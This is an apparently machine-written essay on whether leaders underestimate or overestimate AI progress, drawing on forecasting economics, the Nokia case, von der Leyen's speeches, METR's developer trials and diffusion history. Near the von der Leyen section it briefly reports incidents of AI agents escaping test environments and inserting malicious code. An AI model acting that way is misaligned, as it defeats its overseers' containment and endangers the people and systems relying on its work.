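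The Bass model fits AI imperfectly. Its typical parameter values come mainly from consumer durables, and Bass assumed a product that stays largely unchanged as it spreads. In 1987 he and John Norton extended the model to successive generations of a technology, each taking buyers from the last. When new AI models appear every few months, no generation has time to reach its peak. Managers can also learn about capability from published tests without waiting for others to adopt. The low value of p suggests that few people act on such evidence alone, though some may believe it and wait for other reasons. The economists who expect slow change rely on the even longer lags of older technologies.

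### How often people update

Economists have measured how long people rely on old information, mostly using inflation forecasts. In the sticky-information model that Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis proposed in 2002, people update only now and then because gathering and digesting news takes time and effort. In each period a share λ of people learns nothing new, while the rest learn everything relevant, so the average time between updates is 1/(1 − λ) periods.

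The average forecast then moves only part of the way after any piece of news, and how far it moved shows how far it still has to go. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, which a journal published in 2015, used this to build a test. They compared the error in the average forecast with the latest revision to it:

outcome − average forecast = c + β · (average forecast − previous average forecast)

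If everyone is up to date, β is zero, because a revision does not help predict the remaining error. In the sticky-information model, β equals λ/(1 − λ).

Suppose 100 people all forecast that the best AI time horizon at the end of the year will be ten hours. News arrives that justifies 20 hours, but only 45 people take it in, so the average forecast rises by 4.5 hours to 14.5. If the outcome is 20 hours, the average is still 5.5 hours too low, which is about 1.2 times the revision. A quarter later, when 45% of the others have caught up, the average is about 17 hours. Anyone who understood this pattern could have improved on the average forecast at the first revision by adding another 1.2 times the revision.

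For professional forecasts of American inflation from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a β of 1.23. This implies that 55% of forecasters learn nothing new in a given quarter, and that a forecaster updates every six to seven months on average. The standard error is 0.50, so the average could be from about four to ten months. But they found similar results for other economic variables and for 12 countries. In their earlier paper, *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (2008), they found that forecast errors take between six months and a year to halve after an economic shock.

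These people forecast the economy for a living, so Coibion and Gorodnichenko regard their delay as a lower bound for everyone else's. By that reasoning, executives who follow AI alongside their other work would probably update less than twice a year.

Even so, the model does not by itself produce tenfold errors, because people in it who have not looked at the news still forecast as well as they can from what they last knew. An executive who learned last year that time horizons were doubling every seven months would have allowed for the doublings since, and would have missed only the acceleration. Large errors arise when people assume that nothing has changed since they last looked. If a group made that assumption but updated as often as the inflation forecasters, its average belief would be about a quarter too low for a seven-month doubling time and a third too low for 3.6 months. To be wrong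 by a factor of ten, people would have to look at AI much less often than economists look at inflation, or see old systems when they look.

Slow revision can also be reasonable. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that the same equation holds if people follow the news constantly but cannot tell lasting changes from noise. Under this interpretation, forecasters put a weight of about 0.45 on new information and the rest on their previous forecast. The two economists also found that the speed of revision varied between economic variables, as expected if noise is part of the cause. AI figures are noisy too, so an official who saw METR's wide interval for Claude Opus 4.5 had good reason not to fully adopt the estimate.

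Forecasters may also revise slowly to protect their reputations. If clients pay for a consistent story, a forecaster may revise a little at a time, which would look the same in the statistics as learning late. Coibion and Gorodnichenko therefore tested consumers, who have no clients, and found similar sluggishness, so reputation is unlikely to be the main reason for slow revisions. The economist Jeff Fuhrer examined individual answers rather than averages in American and European surveys, and found that individuals also underreacted to new information. Reputation may still matter for a consultancy or a ministry that has published an AI forecast under its own name.

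Forecasters update faster when something dramatic happens. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found no important delay in professional forecasts after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also found that delays shrank during recessions and lengthened in the calm decades after the mid-1980s. Steady doubling in AI capability produces few dramatic events, so organisations may ignore several doublings and then revise their views all at once after a famous product or a serious incident. If so, a board's sudden change of mind about AI is poor evidence that AI has suddenly changed.

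Delay cannot explain every underestimate, since Cotra knew METR's results as soon as almost anyone and still forecast too low.

### How officials revise their beliefs

If the main problem is that news arrives late, officials should change their minds once good evidence reaches them. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested this in development aid. They surveyed 400 people, most of them at workshops or the headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers and aid agency staff.

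Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of programmes such as cash transfers on school enrolment. They then saw two hypothetical study results, which Vivalt and Coville had randomly made better or worse than the participant expected. The results came with narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none. Participants then gave their probabilities again, and Vivalt and Coville compared the changes with those that the rules of probability would produce.

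Policymakers started with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. Their expectations as a group matched the spread of results from real studies quite well, but each policymaker was too sure of their own figure. All the groups gave more weight to good news than to bad, and too little weight to how uncertain a result was. In a simulation, six new studies led the typical participant to expect an effect of 4.5 percentage points, when the evidence justified 4.1. The range they considered plausible was 2.2 points wide, when it should have been 3.2.

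Participants typically changed their beliefs too much, rather than too little, given how uncertain the results were. Policymakers did not differ significantly from researchers in either bias, so Vivalt and Coville suggest that the two groups' beliefs differ because they have seen different evidence in the past. This supports the view that the evidence people receive matters more than how they process it.

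Another experiment supports the same conclusion. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020) worked with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities and found that mayors and other officials were willing to spend their own money to learn the results of studies, and updated their beliefs after learning them.

Whether these findings apply to AI depends partly on the reader. An official who promotes technology exports may see a doubled time horizon as good news, while an official responsible for employment may see it as bad. If both give more weight to good news, the same briefing will push their views further apart. Presentation may help readers account for uncertainty. Vivalt and Coville's participants did this better when they saw a study's sample size instead of a confidence interval.

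### What an organisation can recognise

Information can arrive on time and still have no effect because nobody understands what it means. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and use it commercially. This ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows about the subject. As an analogy, they cite a study in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did.

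Prior knowledge also shapes forecasts. A firm needs some expertise to recognise intermediate advances as signs of what a technology will become. Without it, the firm does not revise its expectations, so it sees no reason to invest in learning and becomes even less able to interpret the next advance. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout, and warn that a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, however valuable the new knowledge becomes. For example, a retailer whose staff have never tested an AI system may read that time horizons have doubled and not know whether this matters for its warehouses.

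Cohen and Levinthal argue that firms with little expertise look for new methods only after a disappointment in profits or market share, while firms with more expertise respond to the technology itself. If the theory holds for AI, a company with little expertise will begin to study AI only after losing customers to a competitor that uses it.

Hiring outsiders helps less than one might expect, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns the company's own procedures and needs. Lichtenberg's account of Ford fits this. Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated quality systems that it expected to replace veteran engineers. The systems disappointed, and Ford rehired veterans, who trained the systems and mentored younger staff. Ford has since returned to the top of a leading quality ranking.

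Many companies have put one person in charge of AI. Cohen and Levinthal call such a person a gatekeeper, who follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues. They think this works badly when a technology changes quickly and nobody can tell in advance which department will need a piece of news. In that case, people in many parts of the organisation should have direct contact with the outside. Even a good gatekeeper needs colleagues who know enough to understand what they are told.

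The statistical tests examine how much firms spend on research, not what managers believe. The claim about expectations is therefore a plausible theory drawn from the psychology of learning, and nobody in this literature has measured the size of the resulting errors about AI.

### When waiting is rational

A sceptical manager could reply that a company should not hurry to learn about tools that will soon be obsolete. Suppose connecting an AI tool to a company's systems costs $600,000, and the tool then saves $40,000 a month. A year later, a better tool appears that saves $120,000 a month but needs a new connection at the same price. By then, a company that bought the first tool has lost $120,000, while one that waited has lost nothing and can buy the better tool on the same terms. This argument gets stronger the faster AI improves, so slow adoption may be evidence that managers understand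 the pace well.

In Cohen and Levinthal's theory, learning is cumulative, which suggests a reply. If the company's staff learned enough from the first tool to install the second for $400,000, the early buyer comes out $80,000 ahead. The company that waited is also less able to judge whether the new tool is good enough to buy.

The reply depends on how much of the learning lasts. Cohen and Levinthal accept that when anyone can use outside knowledge without special expertise, a firm gains no absorptive capacity from its own research. AI may be moving in that direction, since newer systems often need less careful instruction than older ones. Tricks for phrasing requests to last year's model are probably worth little now. But a company still benefits from knowing which of its records are unreliable, which mistakes are expensive and who has to check the output, whatever model comes next.

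Organisations therefore often have good reason to delay buying AI, but rarely to delay finding out what it can do. The insurer could test each important new model on the same 50 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows, which would take a few days and require no contract. Its managers could then base a decision to wait another year on what current models can do. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that waits for good reasons from one that hasn't noticed the change, so low adoption figures don't show how many leaders misjudge the pace.

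### What Nokia's managers did not report

Bad news can also get lost inside an organisation. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) examines how Nokia lost the smartphone market. Nokia's share of world smartphone sales fell from 49% in 2007 to 34% in 2010, while Apple's rose from 3% to 16%. Vuori and Huy conducted 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts, and checked the accounts against internal documents where they could.

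Nokia's leaders learned about the iPhone early. They had fairly good specifications about a year before the launch, and the chief executive pressed for a touch screen in every meeting of the executive group. One top manager recalled that his hair stood on end when he heard which operating system Apple would use, because Apple had decades of experience with it.

The leaders misjudged their own organisation. Many middle managers were afraid of their superiors, some of whom had a reputation for shouting and pounding the table, and of colleagues who might retaliate if they pointed out problems. They promised deadlines that they privately thought impossible. One said a supervisor told staff to move the data points on a chart to make progress look better before the chart went to senior executives. According to a top manager, products came out one or two years late, but people always said they were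 one or two months away. So nobody began the improvements that would have taken six months.

Top managers contributed to this by preferring people who gave confident answers and taking responsibilities away from some who objected. They also hid their alarm, because publicly admitting that Nokia's existing software was inferior would have hurt its sales. Few of them understood software well enough to tell from a prototype how much work remained.

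Nokia's middle managers saw little threat from competitors. They compared the phones that Nokia was planning with the phones its rivals had already released, and concluded that they had nothing to learn from those rivals. Some dismissed the first iPhone because it lacked a fast 3G connection. Companies could easily make the same comparison with AI. A technology department may compare the assistant it hopes to finish next year with the public model it tested last year. If the assistant takes a year to finish and capability doubles every seven months, public models will by then be about 11 times as capable as the one the department tested.

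The study is limited because Vuori and Huy chose Nokia as an extreme case, and most of the interviewees were explaining a famous failure several years later, when blaming fear may have been more comfortable than admitting poor judgement. But 21 of the 23 informants who saw the finished explanation agreed with it, and Vuori and Huy found references to an atmosphere of fear in documents from the period. Their later study, *Regulating Top Managers' Emotions During Strategy Making* (2022), describes how other groups helped Nokia's top managers contain their emotional reactions while the company moved from phones to network equipment, so leaders are not bound to repeat the pattern.

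Fear within an organisation can make leaders overestimate AI as well as underestimate it. Employees who expect AI to replace them have a reason to report its failures and keep quiet about its successes. But when a chief executive has announced an AI strategy, project leaders have the same motive as Nokia's middle managers to say that the pilot is going well. The chief executive may then have an outdated view of what the best systems can do and still overestimate what AI is doing for the company.

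## Third view: leaders overrate AI

Critics of AI hype, many of them AI researchers, worry about leaders who overrate AI. They say decision-makers hear about it mainly from the people who sell it, see demonstrations rather than daily use, and benefit from appearing to adopt it early. Their evidence includes a speech by the president of the European Commission, a trial with experienced programmers, and companies that cut staff and then started hiring again.

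### Who informs leaders, and what they see

Few ministers or executives can judge an AI system themselves, so they rely on people who can. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how policy leaders defer to an overlapping community of experts made up of computer scientists, think-tank researchers and technology executives. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement that AI might cause human extinction. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited AI developers' alarm when he proposed steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini object that he treated the statement as expert consensus, when experts disagree deeply, even about whether AI will transform society.

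Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, argues that AI companies need the promise of AGI to attract investment, and that politicians with several crises and no solutions are tempted to believe in it. The term has no fixed meaning. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described AGI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million. If both tell a minister that AGI is close, they are predicting different things.

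Demonstrations can mislead even when nobody lies. Suppose an AI system has an even chance of completing a two-hour repair to billing software. Someone who records five independent attempts has a 97% chance of capturing at least one success, but customers will see the system fail on about half of such repairs. Real work also involves many steps. If an assistant for insurance claims gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, and a single mistake spoils the claim, it will complete only 36% of claims correctly, even though almost any single step would look impressive in a demonstration.

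Leaders also have reasons to act before the evidence is in. Fisher and Severini argue that people who believe a transformation is coming feel pressure to move first, because a rival might gain a lasting lead. A chief executive can also receive praise for an AI strategy on the day it is announced, a year or two before the results arrive.

### Von der Leyen's budget speech

In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (20 May 2025), Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued for a more flexible EU budget. She said the EU commits 90% of its long-term budget in advance, so it can't respond quickly to unforeseen events, and gave AI as an example. When governments negotiated the current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She continued, "Now we expect this to happen already next year."

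Von der Leyen used the verb "approach", but some later accounts made her claim stronger. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) says she claimed that AI would reach human-level reasoning by the next year. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, describes the remark as about superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people, though she did not use that word.

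The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the statement. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission replied about three months later that it had drawn on its staff's professional knowledge and on scientific literature. It named Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Amodei, Altman and Huang run companies that profit from high expectations of AI.

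On 10 November 2025, 73 scientists published an open letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. They named Amodei, Huang and Altman as her sources and called their claims "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology", according to the extract reprinted in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025). The extract does not mention Bengio, whose inclusion among the Commission's sources weakens the charge that it had listened only to people selling AI. A week later, more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed the letter.

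RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* also reports the reply from the Commission's spokesperson, who said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested and that planning should allow for different scenarios. The reply fits the purpose of the speech, since a budget needs flexibility if nobody knows when AI will approach human reasoning, and von der Leyen herself had said it was impossible to determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period. But that argument did not require her to name a year, and "we expect" is a stronger phrase than the spokesperson's account of it.

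With 2026 almost over, von der Leyen's forecast looks better than the letter's signatories expected. The best AI systems now outdo nearly everyone at mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. They are still weaker at work that calls for judgement, as METR found in November. Whether this counts as approaching human reasoning depends on the definition, which she did not give, but 2026 was a much closer estimate than 2050 on any reasonable one.

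The signatories' complaint about method still stands, since a forecast can be right without good evidence. The Commission took months to say whom it had relied on, and its answer gave little evidence that anyone had checked their claims. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties also found that ChatGPT had generated a link in the answer, and complained to the European Ombudsman. According to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, a Commission spokesperson replied that staff use AI daily under human oversight.

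Two of the letter's signatories think the problem goes beyond a single speech. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) quote a Commission plan that expects the next generation of models to bring a leap towards AGI. They also object to the Commission's "AI first" policy, under which organisations should consider AI in every strategic decision. Organisations can consider AI without buying it, however, and the direct cost they cite for the Commission's own AI tool, about €7 million over three years, is small for the EU. The electricity use they cite for data centres, 22% of Ireland's total in 2024, matters more, because a government that plans new capacity based on a sales forecast can't easily undo it.

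In her State of the Union address in September 2026, von der Leyen was still citing AI chief executives. She called for Europe to "pace the frontier" and said that the heads of the most advanced companies thought it time to slow down on self-improving models. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech Ambitions*, quote Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute, who complained that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's rhetoric almost wholesale. A company that asks for a slowdown is not obviously advertising its product, though Fisher and Severini cite the investor Marc Andreessen's suspicion that some executives want regulation to keep out competitors. This time von der Leyen also pointed to incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code, which officials can examine without relying on a chief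 executive's word.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

The critics' strongest evidence comes from METR, which also publishes the time horizons that suggest rapid progress. Earlier experiments had usually found that AI speeds up programming. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) distrusted them for two reasons. Some set artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server, which AI models had probably seen many times in training. Others counted lines of code or the number of changes submitted, which can both rise without anyone getting more done if AI writes longer code or people split the same work into smaller pieces.

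Becker and colleagues instead recruited 16 developers to work on real tasks in large, mature open-source projects. The developers had contributed to their projects for five years on average and were paid $150 an hour. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

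The effect of AI is the percentage change in the time a task takes:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

A negative S means AI saves time. The table shows what people forecast or believed, what METR measured, and what each figure would mean for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Source of the estimate | S | Time for a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
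| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers were slower with AI, yet after months of work they still believed it had made them faster. A manager who asked them whether the tools were worth the money would have received a confident but wrong answer. This may be the finding that casts the most doubt on company surveys of AI's benefits, because most of them rely on what staff say about their own work.

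The trial was small, and the 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence that five had contributed. Many of the causes were particular to the setting, where developers worked on codebases of more than a million lines that they knew well and had to satisfy demanding reviewers. The researchers warned that other developers might benefit from AI, and that later models might speed up even the developers in the trial.

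METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers were 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new recruits were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero, but for the returning developers, a task that takes an hour without AI would take 49 minutes with it, compared with 71 in the first experiment.

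METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half of their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, which were probably the ones where it would have saved the most time. One participant finished none of the tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may explain some of the reluctance. It concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

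The same developers had forecast in early 2025 that AI would save them 24% of their time. That forecast was badly wrong for the tools they were using then, but roughly right for the tools available a year later.

### Companies that cut staff too early

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, was one of the loudest advocates of replacing people with AI. In 2023 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said he wanted Klarna to be OpenAI's "favorite guinea pig", according to Gizmodo. The company stopped hiring, and its headcount fell from 3,800 to 2,000. It said chatbots had handled two-thirds of customer service conversations within their first month and were doing the work of 700 agents. In December 2024 an AI-generated copy of Siemiatkowski presented the company's results.

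By May 2025 Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again. Siemiatkowski said the company had put too much weight on cost, which led to "lower quality", according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*.

A figure like Klarna's two-thirds can mislead a board because it is a share of conversations, and the conversations a chatbot can finish are likely to be the short ones. If a routine question takes an agent five minutes and a difficult one takes 20, a chatbot that handles all the routine questions, two-thirds of the total, does only one-third of the work and leaves the difficult questions to people.

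But the reversal was smaller than the headlines suggested. Klarna had shrunk by not replacing people who left, rather than dismissing them, and heise online's *After AI offensive* reports that several thousand human agents had remained available to customers. Siemiatkowski was still enthusiastic about AI, but he had misjudged how much of the service he could hand over to it at once. That is a mistake about AI's effect more than its capability.

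In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing and that the bank had to offer overtime and ask team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised to the staff, and admitted that it had not adequately considered whether it still needed the jobs. The bank was wrong about its current call volume, which it could have checked in its own records.

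These cases became news because the companies reversed themselves in public. Companies whose cuts worked have less reason to talk about them, and those whose cuts failed quietly may never do so. Ivanova (2025) reports on a broader IBM survey in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*. Only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return, and companies extended even fewer across the whole business. This is good evidence that the promises were too high, but the other projects did not necessarily lose money, and the survey, from the spring of 2025, mostly concerns tools that companies chose in 2024 or earlier.

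Research on managers suggests why companies make such commitments without a way to reverse them. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey analysed more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market that finance chiefs made over ten years. Each finance chief gave a range meant to contain the market's actual return 80% of the time, but the ranges contained it only 36% of the time. If the forecasts were otherwise unbiased and the errors followed a bell curve, the ranges would have had to be about 2.7 times as wide to reach 80%. Finance chiefs who were too sure about the market were also too sure about their own companies, and those companies invested and borrowed more.

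An executive with the same overconfidence might be 80% confident that an AI system will save between 10% and 20% of a department's costs, when a range that deserved that confidence would run from about 1% to 29%. The company would regret its staff cuts if savings were near 1%, and would regret having planned so little if they were near 29%. Overconfidence of this kind therefore makes leaders act on a single figure, rather than overrate AI in particular. If that figure is too high, cutting staff is an expensive mistake.

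### The age of the critics' evidence

Critics often cite a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society. Salvaggio reported in March 2025 that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Since then, the estimated time horizon of the best AI model has grown from about an hour to more than METR's tasks could reliably measure.

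The survey's question also limits what its results can show. Researchers judged whether larger versions of the same models would be enough to reach AGI, but gave no date for it. A researcher could doubt that scale would be enough and still expect developers to find a better method. Besides scaling up their models, developers also made heavy use of reinforcement learning. Most decisions about AI do not depend on AGI anyway. An insurer that wants to know whether AI can settle its claims learns little from most researchers' view that AGI requires new methods.

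The financial interests of AI executives are a good reason to check their claims, but they do not make the claims false. Some of the claims have been wrong. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recalls that Elon Musk predicted AI more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025. At that point, the best system on METR's measure was failing half of its five-hour tasks. The same article reports that a panel of experts gave a 23% chance to rapid progress by 2030, roughly as AI executives describe it. But an official who discounted everything companies said would have missed some real progress, which specialists without a product to sell underestimated. In 2022 an earlier panel expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and it did so in 2025.

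Newer evidence of AI's benefits has some of the weaknesses that Becker and colleagues identified. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that AI coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers if each line of code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his METR colleagues disagree, and one would expect AI to write longer code. Instead of counting lines, Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce the changes that people had made to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of working days, a single contributor made changes that would have taken the engineer more than 24 hours. The estimates depend on the AI models' judgement, but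 they would have to be very wrong for AI to have slowed contributors down.

People can overrate the tools they have and still underrate how fast the tools improve. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR suspects that such figures are too high, and its own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest ones. Yet respondents forecast that the multiple would reach only 2.5 by March 2027, a rise of 0.5 after an estimated rise of 0.7 the year before. That is below even a straight-line projection of their own estimates.

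## Fourth view: leaders who expect slow change are mostly right

Some economists and computer scientists think most leaders are about right to expect AI's effects to come slowly. On this view, planners should pay more attention to how many organisations use AI, what they use it for and what results they get than to the best model's latest scores.

### AI as normal technology

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their term "normal" includes technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society as those did, over decades and under people's control, and they reject the picture of AI as a new species that outthinks its makers.

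*AI as Normal Technology* describes four stages that a technology passes through before it has its full effect. In slides with the same title, Narayanan gives an example of each from AI. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. A company turns it into an application, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters use the application to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, society adapts, in this case to extreme personalisation, where software made for one person might become ordinary.

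Methods can improve quickly because researchers try out ideas on computers and score the results at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even methods to improve more slowly where the necessary knowledge comes only from practice. For example, no document describes exactly how a particular hospital runs its wards at night, so an AI system could learn this only from experience or from experiments, which are slow, expensive and sometimes unethical.

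Applications take longer because customers need them to work nearly every time. A self-driving taxi service has to complete millions of good trips, while a demonstration needs only one. Developers learn what goes wrong from real trips, but they can add trips only as fast as safety allows. This is a large part of why driverless taxis arrived well over a decade after the first successful prototypes.

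Early adoption depends on whether users can trust the product, and users are right to adopt slowly where mistakes can kill. Epic, an American supplier of hospital software, sold a tool that warned doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but when University of Michigan researchers tested it on their hospital's patients in 2021, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18% of admitted patients. The tool used whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics as one of its signals, so some of its correct warnings in testing came after a doctor had spotted the infection.

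Adaptation is the slowest stage, because companies have to reorganise work, professions have to change their training, and legislators have to decide who is liable. Suppose a new way of settling insurance claims takes 15 years, with one for building the model, two for the product, four for the first insurers to try it and eight for the industry to reorganise. If AI developers become ten times as fast at building models, the total falls to 14.1 years. If they also build the product ten times as fast, it falls to 12.3. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics largely about whether AI can shorten the 12 years of trials and reorganisation.

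The argument does not depend on AI models being disappointing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who accepted their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. An executive who expects slow change because the latest chatbot seemed unimpressive makes the same forecast for a different reason, and the next model could undermine that reason.

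### The missing quadrant

By November 2026 the two had conceded more about the speed of AI progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still hold that human and organisational change will determine how fast its effects arrive.

Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions on a chart with two axes, which measure how seriously people take AI's potential and the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Many AI chief executives are high on the first axis and low on the second, since they expect superintelligence to clear away any obstacle. More surprisingly, the same corner includes some of the industry's fiercest critics, who see slowing AI capability as the main way to stay safe. People in the opposite corner treat today's professions and rules as fixed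 and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves high on both axes and find few others there.

Their example is medicine. Someone who believes that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases overlooks clinical trials, which take years however quickly AI finds a promising drug. Sceptics stop at this objection, but Kapoor and colleagues also want to ask whether drug testing itself could go faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change. The pace of diffusion therefore depends partly on what officials do. A health minister who assumes that trials will take ten years, and so does nothing to speed them up, helps make the assumption true.

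They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they expect less from it than many forecasters do, because they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended tasks. They have started testing this by having AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the test with better models.

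This view is now hard to refute with evidence about capability, because its defenders already expect capability to grow. Large effects across many industries within a year or two of a new capability would be strong evidence against it.

### How long earlier technologies took

The historical evidence for slow diffusion is good. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long countries took to start using 15 technologies after their invention, from steamships to the internet. They used data from 166 countries over two centuries. Nobody recorded when most countries first used most of these technologies, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from the shape of later growth. In simplified form, their model of a country's usage is

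ln(usage) = a + b · ln(t − v − D) + other terms

Here t is the current year, v the year of invention and D the country's lag in years, so t − v − D is the time since the country started using the technology. The constant a reflects how intensively the country uses it, and the other terms cover things like income. The logarithm grows quickly at first and then flattens, so a country whose telephone use was still rising steeply in 1950 had probably started more recently than one whose use had levelled off.

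The average lag was 45 years, but lags ranged from more than a century for steam and motor ships to about 15 years for mobile phones and less than ten for the internet. They shortened throughout the two centuries, starting long before computers existed. A technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years faster on average, which adds up to 43 years over a century.

A planner in a rich country cannot use the 45-year average directly, because it includes many poor countries that waited much longer. It also covers only the time until a country starts using a technology, not the time it takes for use to spread within the country. In later work with Martí Mestieri, Comin found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in how soon they start using new technologies but widened in how much they use them. AI has nearly eliminated the delay before first use,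 since people in most countries could open ChatGPT within months of its launch, but the spread of use within each country may still take years.

Electricity in American factories shows what happens in those years. Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1900, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half. Steam-powered factories had one engine that turned shafts and belts throughout the building, so owners put the machines wherever the shafts could reach them. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor, moved to single-storey buildings and arranged the machines in the order of the work.

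A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is roughly where those early adopters were. The comparison is imperfect because a factory owner had to wait until a building wore out before replacing it, while many office procedures exist only as software and habits, which are easier to replace.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts the statistics that leaders use to judge whether a technology is working. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain that a company adopting a general-purpose technology invests staff time in new procedures, training and cleaner data. Official statistics mostly record the cost of this work but not the assets it creates, so measured productivity follows a J shape, falling at first and rising later.

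Suppose each of a company's 100 employees produces goods worth $100,000 a year. The company assigns 20 of them to redesign its work around AI in the first year and keeps ten of them on the redesign in the second. The redesign raises the annual output of each employee doing ordinary work to $110,000 in the second year and $125,000 in the third. The last column counts the redesign as output, valued at what the people working on it would otherwise have produced.

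| Year | Staff on the redesign | Output sold | Output per employee, as measured | Output per employee, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 20 | $8.0 million | $80,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 10 | $9.9 million | $99,000 | $110,000 |
| 3 | 0 | $12.5 million | $125,000 | $125,000 |

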